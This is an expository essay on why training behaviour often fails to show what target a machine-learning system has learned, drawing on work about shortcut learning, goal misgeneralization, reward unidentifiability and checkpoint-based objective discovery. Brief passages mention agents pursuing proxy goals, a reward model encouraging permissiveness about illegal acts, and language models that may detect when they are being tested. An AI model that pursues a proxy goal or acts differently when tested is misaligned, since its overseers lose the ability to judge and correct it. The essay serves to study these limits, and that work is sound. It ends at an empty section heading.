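# Identifying what a machine-learning system has learned to track from its behaviour in training

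## When do two different targets look the same in training?

Designers train a machine-learning system by giving it inputs together with correct answers, or a reward for good performance, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well. Usually nobody specifies which property of the inputs the system should respond to. If two properties always occur together in the training examples, a system that responds to either one earns the same score, so it may learn to respond to the one the designers did not have in mind. The designers may not notice until the two properties stop occurring together, often after the system is in use. Researchers study this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, underspecification and, for systems that act in an environment, goal misgeneralization.

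A small example shows most of the difficulty. Half of the training pictures show a single red circle, for which the correct answer is 1, and half show a single blue square, for which it is 0. The designers want the system to detect circles. After training, it answers correctly for every picture.

Two colours and two shapes make four possible figures. A yes/no rule assigns 1 or 0 to each figure, so there are sixteen such rules. Training fixes the answers for the red circle and the blue square and leaves the other two figures open, so four rules fit.

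| Rule: answer 1 if the figure is... | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and a circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or a circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect training score eliminates the other twelve rules but doesn't distinguish among these four. The number of rules that fit grows quickly with extra cues. If every red circle in training is also large and every blue square is also small, there are eight possible figures but training still fixes the answers for only two, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

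The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in training. In this example, the probability is one half for the red circle, one half for the blue square and zero for everything else. The distribution's *support* is the set of inputs it can produce, here just those two. An *off-distribution* input is one that is outside the support, such as a red square, or so rare that it is effectively absent from training. A *target* is the property or goal that a system's behaviour follows. The *intended target* is the one its designers wanted (here, being a circle), and a *proxy* is some other property that goes with it in training (here, being red).

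Two targets are *observationally equivalent* when they require the same behaviour on every input in the support, as all four rules in the table do. A *conflict input* is one on which two targets require different behaviour, and the *disagreement rate* is the probability that a random training input is a conflict input. Here that rate is zero for every pair of rules. An input can be a conflict input for one pair of targets but not for another. For example, a red square separates "red" from "circle", but not "circle" from "red and a circle", since both give 0. Adding red squares to the training set with the answer 0 would therefore leave two rules that fit, and designers would also need to add blue circles to separate them.

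*Behaviour* here means a system's outputs, such as its answer about a picture or its action in a game. Systems with identical outputs may still differ in their confidence in each answer, the order in which they mastered their examples, or any reasoning they write down. Whether those differences reveal which target each system has learned is a separate question.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify pictures as stars or moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solved the task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures could not distinguish them. People would normally use shape, but the network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell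 to chance when the figures appeared elsewhere.

### Rare conflicts, missing conflicts, impossible conflicts

Targets can be hard to separate for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Conflict inputs sometimes occur in training, but rarely. Suppose one training picture in a thousand is a red square with the answer 0. The colour rule gets that picture wrong but still scores 99.9 per cent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper calls a training situation "distinguishing" if perfect pursuit of the proxy there can reduce reward under the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training. Suppose that training may stop at any policy (any way of choosing actions) whose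 average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, because this policy loses nothing in the other situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α.

The theorem shows that a proxy-following policy *can* survive training. Whether training produces one depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some of the rules that fit its data rather than others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which it did. The agent moved around a grid where apples earned reward, monsters cost it, and shields protected against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. Shields never earned reward, so the agent's experience did contain the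 information that they were only a means. Even so, in tests of 200 steps, the agent kept favouring shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not do this.

In other cases the conflict inputs exist, but the training distribution never produces them. The red square in the original example is one such case. Another example is the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "move right" had been observationally equivalent in training, and a million more levels of the same kind would not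 have changed that, because the training set lacked levels with the coin in other places.

Some targets cannot be separated by any input. A detector of squares might respond to four sides or to four corners, but every polygon with one has the other. The clearest formal examples come from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function (the numbers it tries to maximise) from what it does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states has the same best course of action, in every environment, as an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each number in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, a matter of units. They use *experimental*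 unidentifiability for reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the current environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. An experimenter who can choose the environments freely can remove this second kind completely with few experiments.

Some inseparable pairs are harder to recognise than a change of units. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on an older result about bonuses. Each state s can have any score Φ(s), and every move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards. The new reward function can look very different from the old one, but the best behaviour stays the same, because over a whole run the bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

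Skalse and colleagues also consider ambiguity harmless for a given use if all the candidates that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. By this standard, the four rules in the table are interchangeable for a system that will only ever receive red circles and blue squares, but not for one that also receives a blue circle.

Philosophers of science have known a related problem, *underdetermination*, for over a century. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that evidence may fail to settle which theory to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes choices that present evidence leaves open from those that all possible evidence would leave open. The coin problem was the first kind, since moving the coin resolved it, while rescaled rewards are the second. Some philosophers are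 unimpressed by underdetermination in science, and the encyclopedia quotes Philip Kitcher's demand that the doubter first produce a serious rival theory. That demand is fair in physics, where rivals are hard to find, but has much less force for a trained system, because anyone can write down its rival targets in a table. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Quine's idea to machine learning and attributes the problem to "inference from finite evidence". That explanation doesn't quite fit the two-cue example, because the same four rules would fit even an infinite supply of red circles and blue squares.

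### The pneumonia classifier

A famous medical case often appears alongside the coin example, though it works differently. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

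To test whether the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at both, the network scored about the same on familiar hospitals (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good but indirect evidence that the networks used the hospital, and retellings tend to overstate it. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, but that accuracy (above 99.9 per cent for both systems) belongs to a separate network, which Zech's team trained to identify the hospital.

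"Comes from Mount Sinai" and "shows pneumonia" were not observationally equivalent, because about two thirds of the Mount Sinai images were negative. Using the hospital as a cue raised the network's training score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the proxy. They contrast it with underspecification, where many predictors do equally well in training and the procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. The coin example is a case of underspecification.

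The difference matters when checking a system, because a proxy that improves the score can be detectable in ordinary test data. The pooled network scored 0.931 on the two hospital systems together but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, which suggests that much of its success came from telling the hospitals apart. There was no such evidence in the coin agent's training performance.

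A network can carry information about where a scan came from without that information being, by itself, why the network fails. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, examined eight ways of encoding brain scans from 17 public datasets. Every encoding allowed a simple classifier to recognise the type of scan within each dataset, but most failed on a dataset left out of training. Four different methods of removing information about which dataset a scan came from never improved the transfer. The encodings failed to transfer because the differences between scan types took a different form in each dataset. Evidence that a model relies on information about origin therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as its pattern of mistakes. The tissue-image models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center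 Differences* (2025) all represented the medical centre strongly, and their classification errors traced back to images of other classes from the same centre, which is much stronger evidence of reliance than the representation alone.

### Knowledge, cause and content

"What has this system learned to track?" can mean at least three things: what an observer can know from the available evidence, what causes the behaviour, or what some internal state is about, which philosophers call its *content*.

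Suppose that in the two-cue network the only working connections run from the red channel of the image, so colour causes its answers. We could confirm this with an *intervention*, which changes one factor from outside while holding the others fixed. If we turned the circle into a square and kept it red, the answer would still be 1. Colour causes the answers whether or not anyone runs this test, but someone who sees only the network's answers to red circles and blue squares cannot know that. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that there is no fact about what the network tracks just because its training behaviour doesn't reveal it.

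A unit inside the network becomes active whenever a red circle appears, and it could represent redness, circles, or just the answer being 1. Knowing which pixels activate the unit may not settle which of these it represents. Philosophers have the same disagreement about a cell in a frog's eye. They know what makes it fire but still argue over whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". We can also discuss targets without deciding what the unit represents. When Shah and colleagues call behaviour "consistent with a goal", they mean only that the system performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, and they add that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in that sense.

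## Can behaviour on the training distribution separate targets that agree on it?

Behaviour on the training distribution cannot separate targets that agree on it. Suppose an observer knows that a system follows either the colour rule or the shape rule, and records a series of training inputs with the system's answers. To get the probability of the whole record, we multiply together, for every input, the chance that training produces it and the chance that the system gives the recorded answer. The first chance is the same under both rules, because the rule doesn't affect which inputs turn up. The second is 1 if the rule requires that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and both rules require the same answer to every input that training can produce. The record therefore has the same probability under both rules.

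Bayes' rule gives the effect on the observer's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(record | colour) / P(record | shape)

The fraction equals 1, so an observer who began at three to one in favour of colour is still at three to one after a million pictures.

The pictures carry some information. If all sixteen rules start equally probable, at 1/16 each, the answers to one red circle and one blue square eliminate twelve of them and raise the other four to 1/4 each. Colour and shape are both among those four, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change.

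A cleverer test cannot do better. Any test turns the record into a verdict, "colour" or "shape". Let q be the probability that the verdict is "colour". Each record is as likely under one rule as under the other, so q is the same whichever rule the system follows. The test is right with probability q if the rule is colour and 1 − q if it is shape. If the two rules were equally probable to begin with, that averages to one half. If colour was three times as probable as shape, the observer's best policy is to answer "colour" whatever the record, which will be right 75 per cent of the time.

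Choosing the inputs by hand does not help separate the two rules if every input comes from the support. Each choice can depend only on earlier inputs and answers, which have the same probabilities under both rules. The proof also covers systems that answer partly at random, provided both rules give each answer the same probability on every input in the support. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related theorem for language models that may detect when someone is testing them.

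Engineers usually choose between trained models by comparing their scores on examples held back from training. Because those examples come from the same distribution as the training data, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the scores cannot identify the model that will do best on other distributions without further assumptions. They trained several networks side by side on the same data, with a penalty whenever small changes to an input affected two networks' outputs in similar ways, which pushed the networks towards different features. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that real images would never show. On a set of questions about photographs, three of these networks gave identical answers to most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. Training can therefore find different rules that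 score equally well, and the data do not determine which rule is right. Teney and colleagues note that a bird classifier should rely on shape rather than colour and texture, while the opposite preference would be sensible for traffic signs.

### Exact scores

Suppose the system outputs a number, and the observer can read it to any precision. Let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, let shape be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, and let

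score = a × colour + b × shape.

A red circle scores a + b and a blue square scores 0. If the red circle scores 10, the observer learns only that the two weights sum to 10.

| a | b | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | −3 | 10 | 0 | 13 | −3 |

The system in the last row counts roundness *against* a figure, although it gives every circle in training a high score.

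A richer set of pictures may not help either. Suppose colour runs continuously from 0 (blue) to 1 (red) and shape from 0 (square) to 1 (circle), with the two always equal. There are infinitely many inputs, but the score for each is (a + b) times the shared value. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity.

A single picture with slightly unequal cues would be enough to work out a and b. If colour is 0.6, shape is 0.5 and the score is 5.3, then 0.6a + 0.5b = 5.3. Since a + b = 10, this gives a = 3 and b = 7. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the score, and a reading of 5.4 would have given a = 4. It also depends on the formula being right, and a real network might respond to strongly conflicting cues in some additional way that a mild mismatch never triggers.

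### Rare conflict inputs

Now suppose the two rules disagree occasionally. If the disagreement rate is e, the chance that n independent training inputs include no conflict input is (1 − e)ⁿ. Take e = 0.0001, or one input in ten thousand. After 10,000 inputs there is still a 37 per cent chance of having seen none. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, n has to satisfy 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

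n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

A good shortcut is 3/e, so a disagreement rate of one in a million calls for about three million inputs.

How much an observer learns from these 30,000 inputs depends on what they know about them. Someone who examines every input and answer learns which of the two rules the system follows if there is a conflict input, but otherwise the odds between the rules stay the same. For someone told only that the system made no errors, the odds shift by a factor of 20 towards shape, because a system that follows shape was certain to make no errors and one that follows colour had a 5 per cent chance of making none.

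A conflict input can also go unnoticed. If the system answers 1 to a red square, that answer sits among about 15,000 other 1s, and nobody will pick it out without a correct label to compare it with. Even with labels, it looks like a single error in 30,000. If one in a thousand labels is wrong, there will be about thirty other apparent errors, and an engineer could easily dismiss this one as another bad label.

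An engineer who already suspects colour can write both rules as short programs, run them on every picture and list the pictures on which the outputs differ. Someone who has never thought of colour has no reason to group the red squares, so learning from a conflict may take many more than the 30,000 inputs needed for one to occur. That figure also applies only to the training distribution, and conflict inputs may be far more common once the system is in use.

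### Agents and their rewards

An agent that acts over time gives an observer more to look at than a classifier does, and one might hope that a long series of choices would reveal its goal. The first obstacle is potential shaping, the scheme of harmless bonuses from the previous section. It turns the reward R for a move from state s to state s′ into

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) is the *potential* of state s.

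A teaching example in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows why the bonus has to take this form. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with a goal just beyond the fourth. Each step between positions has a reward of −1, the final step to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting, so the direct route earns 100 − 3 = 97. To speed up learning, the designers add 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward between positions now earns 2, while a step back still has a reward of −1. The bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so its best plan is to go back and forth for ever.

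If potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal replace that bonus, each step forward still earns an extra 3, but each step back loses an extra 3. The direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A route with one step back earns 104, compared with 95 under the original reward. Every route to the goal earns exactly 9 more than under the original reward, so the ranking of routes does not change. An observer who sees the bicycle ride straight to the goal cannot tell whether it earns reward only for arriving or for progress as well.

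Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential in any environment. They also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other change to the reward except rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. With discounting, shaping changes the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences in value between actions stay the same. An agent whose mistakes depend on those differences will make the same mistakes under both rewards.

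Watching the agent learn may not help tell the targets apart. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora considered two learners. One receives shaping bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. With suitable starting estimates, the two make the same updates throughout learning.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains when the observer has unlimited data. Perfect agents reveal less than imperfect ones. A perfect agent shows only which actions are best in each state, so every reward function that makes the same actions best will fit. In a standard model of an imperfect agent, the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, which makes larger mistakes rarer. Suppose one action is worth 10 and the other is worth either 9 or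 0. A perfect agent always picks the first action, whatever the second is worth. With the model's randomness setting at 1, the imperfect agent picks the second action 27 per cent of the time if it is worth 9, but only about once in 22,000 choices if it is worth 0.

For this imperfect agent, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping. The other, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call redistribution, arises when an action can have several results, because the agent's choices depend only on the average reward over those results. Their paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that neither ambiguity does any harm as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit such an agent's behaviour rank every possible way of acting in the same order.

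### New environments made of familiar parts

Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training can give different average rewards when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two possible results, each of which happens half the time in training. One reward function gives 0 for both. Another gives 50 for the first and −50 for the second, which also averages 0, so the two functions lead to the same behaviour. If the agent moves to an environment where the first result happens 60 per cent of the time, the average is still 0 under the first function but 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 under the second. Other pairs of rewards that average 0 in training could give −10 or a million in the new environment.

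Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reward function, training environment and new environment. Wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, we can choose any average reward for that action. Some reward function will have exactly those averages in the new environment and still match the original reward function in training.

The theorem is less alarming because its proof allows rewards of any size. If the first result became only slightly more common, at 51 per cent, an average of 10 would require rewards of 500 and −500. If rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, that small change could move this action's average by at most 0.02. The theorem shows what is consistent with the evidence, and it gives no reason to expect that small changes usually overturn an agent's goals.

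Skalse and Abate give an example in which the goal reverses. An agent moves around a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other three directions work in the same way. The reward depends on the direction in which the agent actually moves. These two sets of numbers fit their description:

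| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 are both 1. Under both, trying to go left earns −1 on average, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An agent that pursues the first reward will therefore act identically to one that pursues the second. Suppose the grid stops being slippery, so that every attempt succeeds. If both agents adjust their plans, the first will go right and the second will go left.

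Unlike the red square, which was a new combination of cues, the non-slippery grid has the same squares and actions as the training grid, and every movement in it also occurred in training. Only the proportions of those movements differ, so checking that each individual event had occurred in training would not have revealed the difference.

A change in how heavily the agent discounts the future can have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a stop. Suppose the first reward function gives 5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. A second function also adds 90 for reaching the stop and subtracts 100 for the next leg. If the agent values a reward one step later at 90 per cent of its full amount, the addition and the deduction cancel, and it goes directly under both functions. If it values that reward at 80 per cent, the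 detour is worth 90 − 80 = 10 under the second function, so the agent takes the detour.

Restricting reward to depend only on the state and the chosen action, not on where the action leads, can remove part of the problem. There is then nothing to redistribute, so the transfer theorem no longer applies. This helps only if the agent's true reward has that form.

### Goals and competence

So far the observer has known how well the agent pursues its goal, whether perfectly or with mistakes of a known kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, p(R), but knows all of it, including what the agent would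 do in states that never came up in training.

Even so, the observer cannot rule out any reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

The coin experiment from the previous section can therefore be read in two ways. An agent that ignores the moved coin may not want it, or it may want the coin but be bad at getting it. Moving the coin ruled out only the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin *and* pursues it competently. Every test with a conflict input likewise tests a goal together with an assumption about competence. Choosing the environments freely, as Amin and Singh propose, doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a planner can be incompetent in all of them.

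The difference between the two descriptions matters if we expect the agent to become more competent, because a better planner would go to the coin under one description and to the end of the level under the other. We can ignore the difference if we only want to predict the current agent, since its policy already determines what it will do.

It also matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants. Suppose the possible outcomes range in value from L to H under R, and the helper achieves an outcome with value V. The helper falls short of the best outcome by H − V if the agent's reward is R, and by V − L if it is −R. These shortfalls add up to H − L, so at least one of them is (H − L)/2 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall. Since the agent's behaviour is compatible with both rewards, the helper cannot rule out a loss of that size.

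### Does simplicity help?

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. This would help a little in the two-cue example, since "red" and "circle" are both simpler than "red and a circle". Which of those two is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. English has one word for each, but in a program that works with pixel values, redness is much easier to define than roundness, so a preference for short programs would favour red, the proxy.

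Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity can separate goals from competence. They measure the joint complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both (Kolmogorov complexity). Some absurd descriptions of a person are very short by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, they want only to do exactly what they do, and always succeed. In a third, they want to avoid doing what they do, and fail every time.

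These descriptions are short because converting between a pair and a policy takes only a few program steps. A program that outputs any planner and reward needs one more step, applying the planner to the reward, to output the policy. A program for the policy needs a few more steps to output one of the absurd pairs. In any programming language that can express those steps briefly, no sensible pair can have a much shorter description than the absurd ones.

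A goal and its opposite can also be described by programs of similar length. If we reverse the sign of the reward R and reverse the planner to match, the policy stays the same and the program hardly changes, but it now describes someone who pursues −R as badly as possible rather than someone who pursues R well.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd descriptions are among the simplest. Their conclusion that simplicity would mislead an observer also requires the sensible description to be considerably longer, which they conjecture. They argue that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Opinions about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and a person's judgement of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. They add that people have looked for a simple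 recipe for centuries without finding one.

These points make it likely that the sensible description is long, but it should be compared with the shortest program for the person's *behaviour*, which may be just as long. If the behaviour comes from goals and a planning process, the shortest program for it may encode those goals and run that process. The absurd descriptions would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits would favour the sensible description by about a thousand to one.

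The result about opposite goals is harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on how complicated people are. A few bits might favour the right sign, but which sign they favour depends on the programming language. "Minimise cost" is as short as "maximise reward". The danger is that someone could extract the cost function, mistake it for a reward function and build a machine to maximise it.

People nevertheless routinely attribute goals to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue them, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity. They call them *normative assumptions*. If a man walks into a glass door, people assume he didn't see it, although his behaviour is also consistent with a strong desire to hit it.

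### Odds and facts

The proof at the start of this section concerns how evidence *changes* the odds between two rules, and it does not restrict the starting odds. Suppose engineers have trained a hundred networks of the same design on red circles and blue squares, then tested each on a red square and a blue circle, and found that ninety classified both by colour. For the next such network, they could reasonably start with odds of nine to one in favour of colour. Its answers to more red circles would not change those odds. The engineers can have a well-founded opinion about this network without testing it on a conflict input, but only because they tested others on such inputs.

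Prior knowledge can also make the results about rewards less severe. Skalse and Abate note that their theorems cover the worst case, in which any reward function might be the true one. If the true reward is probably simple and the inference method prefers simple rewards, the inferred reward can be close to the true one with high probability. For this to work, the simple candidates that fit the data must also be similar to one another, and "red" and "circle" are not.

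The proof also gives no reason to doubt that there is a fact about which rule a system follows. For example, the network from the previous section that was wired only to the red channel follows colour, even if nobody ever shows it a red square.

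## Do confidence, errors, learning history or written reasoning give the target away?

The proof in the previous section assumed that both rules give each answer with the same probability on every training input. Real networks may not satisfy that assumption. A network that uses only the red channel works differently from one that uses only outlines, so their behaviour would probably differ somewhere. The differences might appear in their mistakes, their confidence, the earlier versions they passed through during training or, if they are language models, the reasoning they write out. An observer who recorded all of this might identify the target without ever showing the system a red square.

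We call any such record a *trace*. If a trace is equally probable under both rules, the proof still holds. If it isn't, the two targets are not equivalent at this finer level of detail, and the trace is evidence about which one the system learned. But to use that evidence, the observer needs to know roughly how probable the trace is under each rule, and the record of a single system doesn't contain that information. It has to come from an assumption about how such systems work, or from experience with other systems whose targets are known. The only alternative is to assume so much about the system's structure that its outputs on training inputs determine its outputs on all other inputs.

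This is close to a tautology, but it suggests a question to ask about each proposed trace when checking a system: how do you know what the trace looks like when a system follows colour?

### Confidence and errors

Suppose that some training pictures are blurred, and that blur hides shape but not colour. A system that responds to shape should make more errors as the blur increases, and one that responds to colour should not. Say a colour system gets 1 per cent of heavily blurred pictures wrong and a shape system gets 20 per cent wrong. If the system under test gets two out of ten such pictures wrong, the odds shift towards shape by a factor of

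(0.2 / 0.01)² × (0.8 / 0.99)⁸ ≈ 73.

If the system gets all ten right, the odds shift towards colour by a factor of about 8. Confidence could provide the same kind of evidence sooner, because a shape-tracking system's confidence on blurred pictures might fall before it starts getting them wrong.

The method works because a heavily blurred blue square can look round. That picture is a conflict input for a system that goes by apparent shape, since it would be labelled 0 by colour but 1 by apparent shape. "Red" and "looks round" were never quite observationally equivalent, and the extra errors occur on the pictures where they differ.

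The values of 1 and 20 per cent are assumptions, and a real network could violate either. Blur mixes a figure's colour with the background, so a colour system may also make more errors. A shape system may need only the coarse outline, which survives considerable blur. A network could also use shape in sharp pictures and colour in blurred ones. It would make few errors at any level of blur, so the test would suggest that it uses colour, yet it would classify a sharp red square by its shape. Training would encourage this mixture, because colour gives the right answer on blurred pictures where shape doesn't.

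Errors can follow patterns that an accuracy score doesn't show. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using only two labels, "animal" and "object". In a training set of 50,000 photographs, they changed each cat's label to "object" with 30 per cent probability, which made about 3 per cent of all the labels wrong. They then trained a large image network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network labelled roughly 30 per cent of the cats as objects but rarely made this mistake with other animals, although no training label had identified any animal as a cat.

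The overall error rate would not have shown that the mistakes fell on cats. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture a general rule for networks that fit their training labels exactly. Let L be any way of sorting inputs into groups that the same kind of network could learn, from the same number of examples, with an error rate of at most ε. The rule is that the pair (L(x), f(x)), an input's group and the network's answer, has the same distribution as (L(x), y), its group and its label, to within ε. For example, AlexNet, an older network, named the right category for only 56.5 per cent of photographs in a 1,000-category test that included 116 kinds of dog. But it called 20.9 per cent of the dogs terriers, close to the true share of 22.4 per cent.

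Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture, under mild assumptions, for a simple method that gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30 per cent of the cats in training are mislabelled, about 30 per cent of new cats will most closely resemble a mislabelled example. The cat result did not hold for a simpler type of network that couldn't tell cats from dogs even with correct labels, or for a network whose training stopped before it had fitted all the labels.

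Sorting the training pictures by colour gives exactly the same groups as sorting them by shape, so the conjecture makes the same prediction for both cues. Designers could instead plant errors according to a finer feature. Suppose they mislabel 30 per cent of the circles with a slightly uneven outline, and the network then mislabels about 30 per cent of new circles of that kind but few others. Its answers must depend on the outline or on something correlated with it. But sensitivity to outlines helped the network fit the planted errors, and a network trained on correct labels might ignore outlines.

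### Learning history

Suppose networks of a certain design usually master a colour rule in 100 training steps and a shape rule in 1,000. A new network that answers every picture correctly after 120 steps has probably learned colour. Engineers would know those speeds only from other training runs, in which one cue was available without the other. They would also have to assume that the network keeps the rule it learned first, since further training could shift its reliance from colour to shape without changing any of its correct answers.

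A complete training history would be enough to identify the target. Someone who knows the starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the training algorithm and the order of the examples can in principle repeat the training exactly and obtain a copy of the final network. They can then show the copy a red square, or calculate its answer on paper. This avoids giving the original network a new input, but it relies on full knowledge of how the engineers made the network and is effectively a test on a red square.

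Usually the available history consists of *checkpoints*, copies of the system saved at intervals during training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use them to infer what training has been encouraging a language model to do. Their method, Obj-Disco, also needs the scores of the reward model, a separate network that grades responses during training. It builds a short list of objectives in plain English, one at a time:

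1. It finds prompts for which the current list predicts the reward scores badly.
2. A language model reads the responses of successive checkpoints to those prompts and suggests trends, such as longer answers.
3. The method picks the suggestion that most reduces the remaining error in predicting the scores.
4. Other language models check that they can score responses consistently from its description. The objective joins the list if they can and if its average score also follows a smooth curve over the checkpoints.

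Chen and colleagues tested a finished list by training a fresh model on the listed objectives. It consistently earned more than 90 per cent as much of the original reward as the originally trained model had. They also studied a reward model that was supposed to encourage helpfulness but could encourage bad behaviour. In 20 of 34 trials, the method listed a misaligned objective, such as greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. A language model that proposed all the objectives at once from a random sample of responses never did. In a smaller comparison, the full series of checkpoints exposed misaligned behaviour in three trials out of four, compared with one out of four for the first and last checkpoints alone.

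These results are good evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints contain useful information, at least for suggesting hypotheses. Checkpoints can separate length from helpfulness because some responses are long and unhelpful, but the results don't show that the method can separate targets that agree throughout training. If the reward is 1 for each correct answer about red circles and blue squares, a model trained to answer 1 for red figures would receive the same reward as one trained to answer 1 for circles, so either objective would achieve a share of 100 per cent.

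Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In the two-cue example, reward cannot favour colour over shape, so any preference for one of them would have to come from some other feature of the training process.

### Signals hidden in the outputs

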